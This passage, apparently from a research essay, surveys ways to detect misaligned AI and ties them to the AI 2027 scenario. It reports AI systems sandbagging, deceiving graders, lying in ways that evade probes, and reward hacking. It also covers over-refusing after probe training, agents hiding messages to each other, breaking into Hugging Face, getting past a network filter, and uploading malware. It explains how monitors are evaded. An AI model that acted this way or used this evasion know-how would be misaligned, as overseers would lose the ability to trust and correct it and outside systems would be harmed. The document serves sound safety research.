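where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy with it. Models doing their best had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14 on the various tests. When the same models sandbagged, the ratios ran from 1.18 to 10.3. A classifier that saw only these ratios was right 96.2 percent of the time on models left out of its training.

In most of these experiments, Tice and colleagues told the model to fail or used a model trained to hide its abilities behind a password. Mistral Large came closer to sandbagging of its own accord in one experiment. They told it to do its best on a maths test, but one of the files it read contained a warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved about two-thirds of the 30 problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the warning in their written reasoning.

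The method worked much less well on the sandbaggers from the auditing game. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the game, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 where they didn't. Models that had merely been told to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2. Noise improved Cedar's results by as much as 25 percent on two of the tests, but it often improved them even after the researchers had supplied the password, when Cedar had no hidden ability left to reveal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary inefficiency.

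The spread of these results allows a rough estimate of how strongly a positive noise test indicates sandbagging. The standard deviations appear to be 0.116 with sandbagging and 0.076 without. If the improvement ratios followed bell curves, a threshold of 1.1 would flag about 48 percent of the sandbagged tasks and 21 percent of the others, for a likelihood ratio of 2.3. In fact the improvement ratios bunch up near 1, so the true figure could be quite different. But 2.3 is within the range of 2 to 4 required for each of OpenBrain's two anomalies if the story before the vote is to make sense.

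Cedar also had high probe scores and better results with noise, the two anomalies that make OpenBrain suspicious. The combination could easily fail, since the probe gave no usable signal on Oak. Tice and colleagues add that harder tasks may depend on more fragile abilities, which noise would destroy before it disrupted the sandbagging. Agent-4's alignment research is far harder than school maths, so the noise test might find nothing even if Agent-4 is sandbagging.

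### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that its makers chose in advance. Developers who audit a model often don't know what to ask, and Anthropic now has a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. The researchers train both to make the error

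$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

as small as possible, where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. A description that leaves out something important makes the rebuilt vector worse, so training rewards informative descriptions. The finished tools capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The training doesn't directly reward truth, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's thoughts.

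Researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used a tool that describes the model's activations. In one case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which a monitor might have treated as an alarm.

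The references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had worked out the sum before calling the tool and noticed the discrepancy as it answered, without having planned to mislead. They then traced which internal features had contributed to the answer, and this separate method also suggested that the model had computed the result in advance. A probe that averages its score over a whole response would have lost the timing that made the innocent explanation more likely.

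A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview looks worse. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sets of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The descriptions showed it reasoning about a grader and treating the line as a trick to mislead it, but none of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote. This is fairly good evidence that the model intended to deceive, but only to get a better score on one task. Its behaviour resembles Neuro-2's in the AI Futures Project's scenario more than Agent-4's, because nothing in it suggests a lasting plan against the developer.

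### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any token's description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, it never mentioned being tested.

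In a comparison set of 50 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations, and people could read them and rule the flags out.

The researchers had no independent record of what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have. When they rewrote test questions to sound like real requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the measure rose or fell accordingly. These results make it more likely that the tool detects awareness, but they don't calibrate it. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model expressed in its own words, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to represent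 a very long response.

Removing such awareness can be more informative than measuring it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is internally disposed to say, whether or not it ends up saying them. For each layer $\ell$, *Verbalizable Representations* calculates how a small change in the activations there would affect the final layer, averaged over positions in the text and 1,000 prompts:

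$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix, then applying the model's usual method of choosing words to the result, gives a ranked list. The averaging picks out what an activation would make the model produce in general, rather than what it contributes to one sentence.

During alignment tests, the lists sometimes included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden malicious behaviour sometimes appeared. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. A careful auditor would also remove unrelated representations, to check that the change in behaviour doesn't come from general damage to the model.

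The words alone are more ambiguous, because "fictional" also appears when a model is playing a character. It could indicate a suspected test or just an understanding that the conversation is a story. The lens can also miss concepts, since its basic version covers only those that fit in a single token. A model can still write fluently and make many routine inferences with these representations suppressed, so a sandbagging habit like Cedar's might not depend on any of them.

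### Diagnosing a model known to be faulty

The planted faults in two other models were easier to recognize. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit errors in how its answers were scored.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a model with the latter fault, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training had included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.

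An AI agent had to work out the root cause of this behaviour. With the text descriptions, it could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found a description that linked the choice to known biases in reward models, which gave it a motive for the flagged response. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, didn't reliably improve the agent's results. Their features captured individual habits like adding chocolate but not the reason behind them.

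The success depended on reading the right layer, since descriptions from a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but not reward models. The agent also knew from the start that the model was misaligned, and the benchmark included no sound models that it could have wrongly accused. The benchmark therefore measures how well an auditor can explain a known fault. Deciding whether a model has a fault at all is much harder, as the auditing game showed when the blue team suspected every sound model.

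### What developers have concluded

Developers report the results of such audits in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests at its release. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic presents interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, alongside many tests that don't look inside the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for internal features that causally affected the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

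Features with such names don't establish what kind of model has them. Anthropic's analysis of the later Mythos 5 indicated that the model knew some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressions as it took them. But it took them in pursuit of users' goals, and Anthropic still judged its behaviour more aligned than that of other developers' models. A model can know that an action breaks a rule and still take it because it is too eager to serve the user.

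The most recent overall verdicts are favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from the end of June, puts the model's alignment risk at "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". These verdicts cover whole models, as the scenarios require, but they draw on a wide range of evidence and don't show how much the internal evidence influenced them.

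None of these publications reports that a developer found a frontier model to be adversarially misaligned, whether from internal evidence or any other kind. A company could have reached such a conclusion without publishing it. In the published audits of frontier models, researchers mostly use internal evidence to suggest an explanation, which they then check by changing the prompt, inspecting the training data or using another method. The clearest internal signs of a hidden goal come from models in which researchers had planted one.

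To build a case like the one against Agent-4, auditors would have to find the same concealed goal behind many unrelated tasks. Reading activations as text takes too much computation to do everywhere. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors could instead use a probe to choose which passages to read this way.

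## Whether a detector survives training and growing capability

Developers build a probe for one version of a model, then keep training the model. They may even train it on the probe's output, for example by penalising it whenever the probe flags a lie, in the hope of making it honest. The model can avoid the penalty either by telling the truth or by telling lies that the probe misses, and the probe stops flagging lies in both cases.

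### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens. They built about 65,000 examples, each containing a question with an honest and a deceptive answer. In one example, a chief financial officer asks the AI behind an app whether anything unusual has happened recently. The AI's instructions mention that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The honest answer admits this, and the deceptive one denies it.

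The researchers trained a linear probe on 5 percent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The set-up simulates a company whose cheap reviewers prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector flags the lie. An undetected lie received a reward of 2, the truth received 1, and a detected lie received −1.

They then trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that score best. In DPO, the model learns from ready-made pairs of answers without generating any of its own. The table shows three of the resulting models.

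| Training method | Detector's recall | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 percent | 8 percent |
| GRPO | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| DPO | 82 percent | 15 percent |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85 percent once recall fell below about 70 to 75 percent. With DPO, the share of lies stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of recall.

The rewards alone don't explain the jump. Suppose the detector catches a share $t$ of lies and the model can't tell which ones. A lie then earns on average

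$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

A truthful answer earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if $t$ is below one-third. At a recall of 70 percent, a lie would earn −0.1 on average, yet the GRPO models lied most of the time at recalls just below that. They had probably learned which kinds of lies the detector misses. GRPO makes this easier because the model gets feedback on its own answers.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90 percent, a training method with little exploration, and a strong pull towards an honest original model. In GRPO the pull comes from the second term of the quantity that training maximises,

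$$J = R - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the original's, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. At a recall of about 70 percent, raising $\beta$ brought the share of lies close to zero, while lowering it enough produced about 90 percent undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that large companies could rely on this safeguard, since they use ever lower values of $\beta$ to train reasoning models.

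A recall above 90 percent is also hard to achieve. The probe caught about 91 percent of lies when it was allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of honest answers, but only 68 percent when the limit was 0.1 percent. A company that tightened this limit to save its reviewers' time could make a safe training scheme dangerous. The best probes on SHADE-Arena caught only 46 to 73 percent of deceptive steps at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The recall below which training becomes dangerous will differ between datasets, but those probes are far from having a safe margin above it.

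Cundy and Gleave couldn't have used the number of alarms to tell whether a model was deceptive, because the deceptive models rarely set off the detector. The detector's scores would have been more useful. Many lies from the model that lied 93 percent of the time scored just below the threshold but well above honest answers to the same questions. A developer who had those honest answers for comparison could have noticed the difference.

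### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, so their results don't show whether a probe still works on a model after such training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested this at the interpretability company Goodfire in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in that range. A separate file contained the target, but the researchers told the model not to open it. The model could earn the full reward either by opening the file or by noticing the pattern.

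Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the forbidden file in about 15 percent of runs to 100 percent within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on the highest score a probe for forbidden actions gave during the run. The model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that also came with a forbidden file. The model from ordinary training opened that file 99 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent for the models trained with the probe.

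The original probe's accuracy after training depended on how the researchers had used its score. When the score only changed the reward, training favoured responses that scored well. When the researchers also let training adjust the activations directly to lower the score, the original probe became much less accurate. The table compares it with a new linear probe fitted to the trained model.

| Behaviour and use of the probe | Measure | Original probe before training | Original probe after | New probe after |
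|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file, reward only | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the file, direct adjustment | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, reward only | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | |
| Harmful answers, direct adjustment | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The new probes recovered the signal even where the original probe had failed, so the information was still in the activations in a form that a simple probe could read. But longer training did more damage. After 400 updates with direct adjustment, one model's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

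A probe that still works can also be misleading about progress. In the tests on harmful answers, the models trained with the most effective reward refused 14 to 20 percent of safe requests. With further training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harm but were unhelpful.

Many researchers object to this kind of training on principle. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes the worry that if developers penalise bad thoughts that a detector finds, the model may learn to have the same thoughts where the detector can't pick them up. The post leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids this. Goodfire had earlier used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, and its *Features as Rewards* reports that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

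Fel and colleagues accept that the problem is real but argue for measuring it instead of avoiding all such training. Their largest model has 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the favourable results would hold for frontier models. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth writes that the tested models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

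Penalties for cheating have worked less well in other experiments. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks it could pass by cheating. On coding problems, they tried a simple penalty whenever a probe or a text monitor raised an alarm, but the model still ended up cheating in most runs.

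A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and those with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but real detectors make systematic ones, as the rewards in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also suggest.

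Goodfire's results may be better partly because its model could learn to solve nearly every puzzle honestly, so it lost little by leaving the file alone. Wong and colleagues used harder coding problems and found that adding easier ones reduced cheating. If that pattern holds, penalties will work least well where honest success is rare, and OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly on long and difficult tasks. Careful design still helped on two other tasks, where some of Wong and colleagues' improved monitors brought cheating back down to its level before training.

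Researchers have also shown that models can be made to defeat probes, so a probe's good record on an unmodified model is no guarantee.

### What the quick fixes would have to prove

The quick fixes in the race ending of *AI 2027* include a little retraining with a new technique. If that technique rewarded Agent-4 for not triggering the probes, the experiments suggest that Agent-4 may have become more honest, as Goodfire's model did when it stopped opening the file, or may have become like the Cundy and Gleave model that lied 93 percent of the time and rarely triggered the detector.

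Goodfire's researchers could tell which had happened because they could count how often the model opened the file. OpenBrain has no such count of Agent-4's plots. It could instead use a detector that it had kept out of the retraining, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Suppose this detector would stay quiet 90 percent of the time if Agent-4 had become aligned and 40 percent of the time if it hadn't. A suspicion of 69 percent corresponds to odds of about 2.25, so after a quiet reading

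$$2.25 \times \frac{0.40}{0.90} = 1$$

The probability of misalignment falls to 50 percent. This result is much more useful than the absence of an alarm from a detector that OpenBrain had trained against, but it hardly justifies handing over more of the company's research.

OpenBrain could also fit a new probe to the retrained Agent-4. Refitting worked in Goodfire's tests, where Fel and colleagues had labelled examples of the behaviour they were looking for. OpenBrain would need labelled examples of Agent-4 plotting. It gets something close to them in the slowdown ending, from the lies in Agent-4's messages, but not in the race ending.

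None of these experiments tested a model that had information about the detector and was trying to preserve its goals. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" partly because it suggests an intent to conceal, and they see no intent in their results. Training reinforces whatever changes improve the score. Agent-4 could also be deliberately cautious, so a quick fix that worked on their models might fail on it.

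### Reasoning that leaves less of a trace

The most accurate detector in *Did You Lie?*, the chain-of-thought judge, works only if the model keeps writing down what matters.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A passage of the card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* defines monitorability as the extent to which the model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested monitorability both with and without giving the model an incentive to avoid the monitors.

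OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they provide much less evidence about whether it tends to do so on its own. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

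The trade outlet Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on chain-of-thought controllability, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is a problem for monitoring, although Forkast calls it an improvement, because a model with more control over its written reasoning can also leave more out.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before writing the next token. This lets the model do more computation between tokens. The design resembles the neuralese in *AI 2027*, but Astra still writes a chain of thought that people can read.

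Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies might copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

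### A new model needs a new probe

As written reasoning becomes less informative, probes become more important, but they don't transfer easily to a new design. A linear probe's weights fit the activation vectors of one layer in one model. Another model's vectors may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the numbers will generally mean something else. In a looped model, each layer produces a new vector on every pass, so the developer also has to decide which pass to read.

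Agent-4 is an easier case because it starts as a copy of Agent-3, so probes made for Agent-3 might keep working for a while. In Goodfire's tests, the probe for harmful answers still had an AUROC of 0.87 after training without a penalty for harm, so ordinary training doesn't necessarily ruin a probe. But those runs were much smaller than the training that turns Agent-3 into Agent-4, and OpenBrain would have to keep checking the probes against examples whose labels it trusts.

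One of Goodfire's methods avoids this problem for models that write text. A frozen copy of another model reads what the trained model has written, and the probe reads the frozen model's activations. Training can change those activations only by changing the text. The method worked well on the puzzles, but it can't detect a thought that never becomes text, and there is no reason to expect another model to understand Agent-4's neuralese.

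Greater capability could make lies easier or harder to detect. Prompted lies are easier to detect in larger models, and Thomas Fel told Booth that he expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. Cundy and Gleave agree that probes on activations tend to improve with scale. But they expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so even the few lies a detector misses might be enough for a capable model to learn from. They found no clear trend across the three model sizes they tested, but this is weak evidence because the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

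### When the suspect helps to run the test

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain increasingly needs AI to interpret AI. This could go very badly, as it does when Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, but AI can also do interpretability work well.

Fel and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to help find misleading cues in an image model they had trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Every training X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, so the model could succeed in training by spotting the drain. Its accuracy was only 33.3 percent on the group of test patients where it did worst. Claude labelled 120 of the model's internal features and scored how likely each was to be a misleading cue, without labels showing which patients had drains.

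The researchers used the highest-scoring features to discourage the model from relying on such cues. The model's accuracy on its worst group then matched, and in several cases exceeded, the 56 percent they got by training on balanced data. Claude had also found cues they hadn't named, such as heart-monitor leads and text at the edge of the image.

This worked with two safeguards that the race ending lacks. Claude was examining a different, much simpler model, so it had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. The researchers could also check the result on 100 patients whose condition they knew, and accuracy would probably have stayed low if Claude had labelled the features badly. The Oversight Committee has no equivalent test for Agent-5's secret plans.

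Some real tools already use the model under study more directly. In Anthropic's method for turning activations into text, a copy of that model writes the descriptions. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that such a copy can reveal suspicions that the original left out of its reasoning. But the pressure to write informative descriptions is weaker for small details, and a plot might take up only a small part of an activation vector.

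A model that interfered directly with a tool, or with the people who read its output, would be harder to handle. Fel and colleagues mention this danger, which their experiments don't cover, and write that frontier models have already shown some behaviour of this kind. Refitting the probe wouldn't solve this, because the new one would depend on the same computers and data.

### Amodei's target and Nanda's objection

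Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the hopeful view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can steer it, including by choosing the order in which they build things. He wanted interpretability to arrive in time for very powerful models. His goal was for Anthropic to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025).

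The argument for using interpretability to detect deception is that a capable model can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal reasoning should be harder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. In a reply to Amodei's essay, he argued that it applies a lower standard to interpretability than to behavioural tests. Interpretability tools make errors too, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure that they haven't missed it. He doubts that any current approach, internal or behavioural, will lead to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he means about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he isn't committed to that figure.

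Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because it may catch what other methods miss. If three detectors each miss 30 percent of plots and their errors are independent, all three miss $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent. Getting below 0.1 percent would take six such detectors. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because a model that hides its intentions well could defeat several layers at once.

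His later work supports this caution, both the argument with Smith and Chughtai about missing test examples and the experiments with Wong and Engels.

Confidence in interpretability more broadly has fallen and partly recovered. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that methods that had worked on artificially simple models gave disappointing results on real ones in 2024 and 2025. For practical jobs like lie detection, they generally did no better than simpler methods. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter model suggest that about 90 percent of the neuron signals have one main job. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but doesn't think it means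 interpretability will soon be solved. Researchers who know what most neurons do may still not know what a model intends, because that may depend on how thousands of neurons work together.

Amodei and Nanda could both be right, because detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is a much easier goal than guarding against a superintelligence with near certainty. Agent-4 falls between these two cases. The separate questioning that finally exposes it is also on Nanda's list of promising behavioural tests, and doesn't require reading the model's activations.

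Nanda acknowledges that research by AIs could overturn his pessimism. Large numbers of them might do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives, and he doesn't feel able to predict what they would find. But developers would have to trust those AIs, or control them well enough to check their work. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 makes the breakthrough in interpretability and keeps the results to itself.

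## What makes decision-makers act on the evidence

A committee that thinks a model is probably misaligned may still keep using it, because it also has to consider what stopping would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is misaligned, $L$ the loss that stopping would avoid if it is, and $C$ the cost of stopping a model that is in fact sound. Stopping is the better choice when

$$p \times L > (1-p) \times C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

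The fraction on the right is the threshold. Probe readings can change $p$, but the threshold depends on how bad the leaders think each mistake would be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the White House acts because Agent-4 is "more likely than not" misaligned. That puts the threshold at 50 percent, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

### A rival two months behind

Suppose a company's leaders put $L$ at 900 and $C$ at 100, in the same unit of harm. Their threshold is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. If they already think misalignment is 20 percent likely, they should stop even before running a probe.

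Now suppose a rival is two months behind, as DeepCent is in *AI 2027*, and a proper investigation takes three months. The rival would overtake the company during the pause. If the leaders count that as a further loss of 300, $C$ rises to 400 and the threshold to 31 percent.

The rival may also lower $L$, because stopping doesn't prevent the disaster if the rival goes on to build an equally misaligned model. Leaders who think there is an even chance of this should halve $L$ to 450, which raises the threshold to 47 percent.

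| Situation | $L$ | $C$ | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a 20 percent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 900 | 100 | 10 percent | None, the prior is enough |
| Rival overtakes during the pause | 900 | 400 | 31 percent | 1.8 |
| Rival may also build a misaligned model | 450 | 400 | 47 percent | 3.6 |

The follow-up probe in *Did You Lie?* had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 on models trained to hide a belief, if its false positive and false negative rates were equal. That would be just enough in the second case but well below what the third requires.

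The evidence available before the vote suggests a probability of about 69 percent that Agent-4 is misaligned, which is above all three thresholds. A committee member who accepts that figure and still votes to continue must think that stopping a sound model is more than twice as bad as continuing with a misaligned one. Few people would think this if continuing could lead to an AI takeover. More likely, the members who vote to continue don't believe the figure, or they expect Agent-3's monitoring to keep any damage small. A better probe could make the figure more convincing, but it wouldn't show whether the monitoring would limit the damage.

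Smaller steps are justified at lower probabilities. An investigation that costs 10 and has an even chance of averting a loss of 900 is worth starting at any probability above 10/460, or about 2 percent. A weak reading can therefore justify locking a shared memory or reading more transcripts, even if it can't justify a shutdown.

An agreement between rivals would lower $C$, because a company that pauses wouldn't lose its lead. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. The mechanism has to be verifiable because leaders who doubt that their rival has paused will keep the higher threshold.

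### Why a log persuades more people than a probe score

Some safety researchers doubt that evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone outside the team that collected it. If a model breaks into another company's servers, both companies have logs of it, but to accept a probe's score of 0.93, an outsider has to trust the people who chose the training examples, set the threshold and ruled out innocent explanations. Those people may have already wanted to stop work on the model, which would give outsiders a reason to doubt their judgment.

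This distrust can change the decision even when everyone accepts that the flags are real, because the flags' combined likelihood ratio can't exceed $1/q$, where $q$ is the chance that the probe systematically misreads an honest model. Starting from a 20 percent prior that the model is misaligned, a researcher who puts $q$ at 5 percent can reach 83 percent, but a sceptical committee member who puts it at 30 percent can't get past 45 percent. They will vote differently if the threshold for acting is 47 percent.

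Investigators can use a probe reading to find behaviour that would persuade decision-makers to order a shutdown, so the reading doesn't have to persuade them by itself. If an agent produces a million lines of code a day and a probe flags 200 of them, people can read those 200. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, early suspicions similarly lead to a search that turns up lies and contradictions.

This is a good argument for using probes, but it assumes that there is incriminating behaviour to find. Agent-4 has already told many lies when the search begins, but a model that had only formed an intention and was waiting for a chance to act on it might leave investigators with only the probe reading. Behaviour can also be ambiguous. For example, a log of a break-in doesn't show whether the model knew what it was doing.

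### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. The table is based on their own accounts, mainly OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Decision | Evidence behind it | Work lost or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rolls back a training run, February | The model's replies and code comments, which addressed an imaginary reviewer | Three days of training |
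| OpenAI shuts down a family of research models, July | A security alert, then stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's findings | All training and use of the main model involved |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models, August | The Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold on 26 August |
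| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, summer | Transcripts of models breaking into real systems | Several weeks for the training environments |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In May, during training, the agents had begun leaving each other messages in a shared software store. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the store in early July didn't know about the messages. The leaders had the store rebuilt, which happened to wipe the messages, and the evaluations resumed. Within days the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

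On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual requests involving login credentials. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, investigators connected the requests to Hugging Face the next day, when both companies found that they were looking at the same credentials. OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the model family by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, less than a week after the alert and nearly eight weeks after the first warning.

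One agent in OpenAI's evaluations wrote in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then thought of its goal. OpenAI didn't need a probe to find this evidence, but it hadn't been running its chain-of-thought monitors on those evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve how well they recognise this kind of behaviour.

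OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a second cause of the August pause, early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. These signs weren't evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had committed in advance to pausing at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI says the whole response involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a sum.

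Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one. It began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and reported three incidents a week later. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, as Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a congressional letter. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that its first scan had missed.

The February rollback was much quicker and sacrificed much less training. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Neither behavior proves that a model is working against its developer. But returning to an earlier version meant losing only three days of training, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence.

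OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Reuters, OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. The stoppage followed a real incident. Shelving the release is closer to the choice OpenBrain faces, because OpenAI acted on test results, but those results still concerned behaviour that people could observe.

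### What Mythos 5's activations added

Anthropic used activations to investigate its incidents, after it had already paused some of its work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

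Anthropic first reported that the model had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation. In its fuller assessment, it writes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

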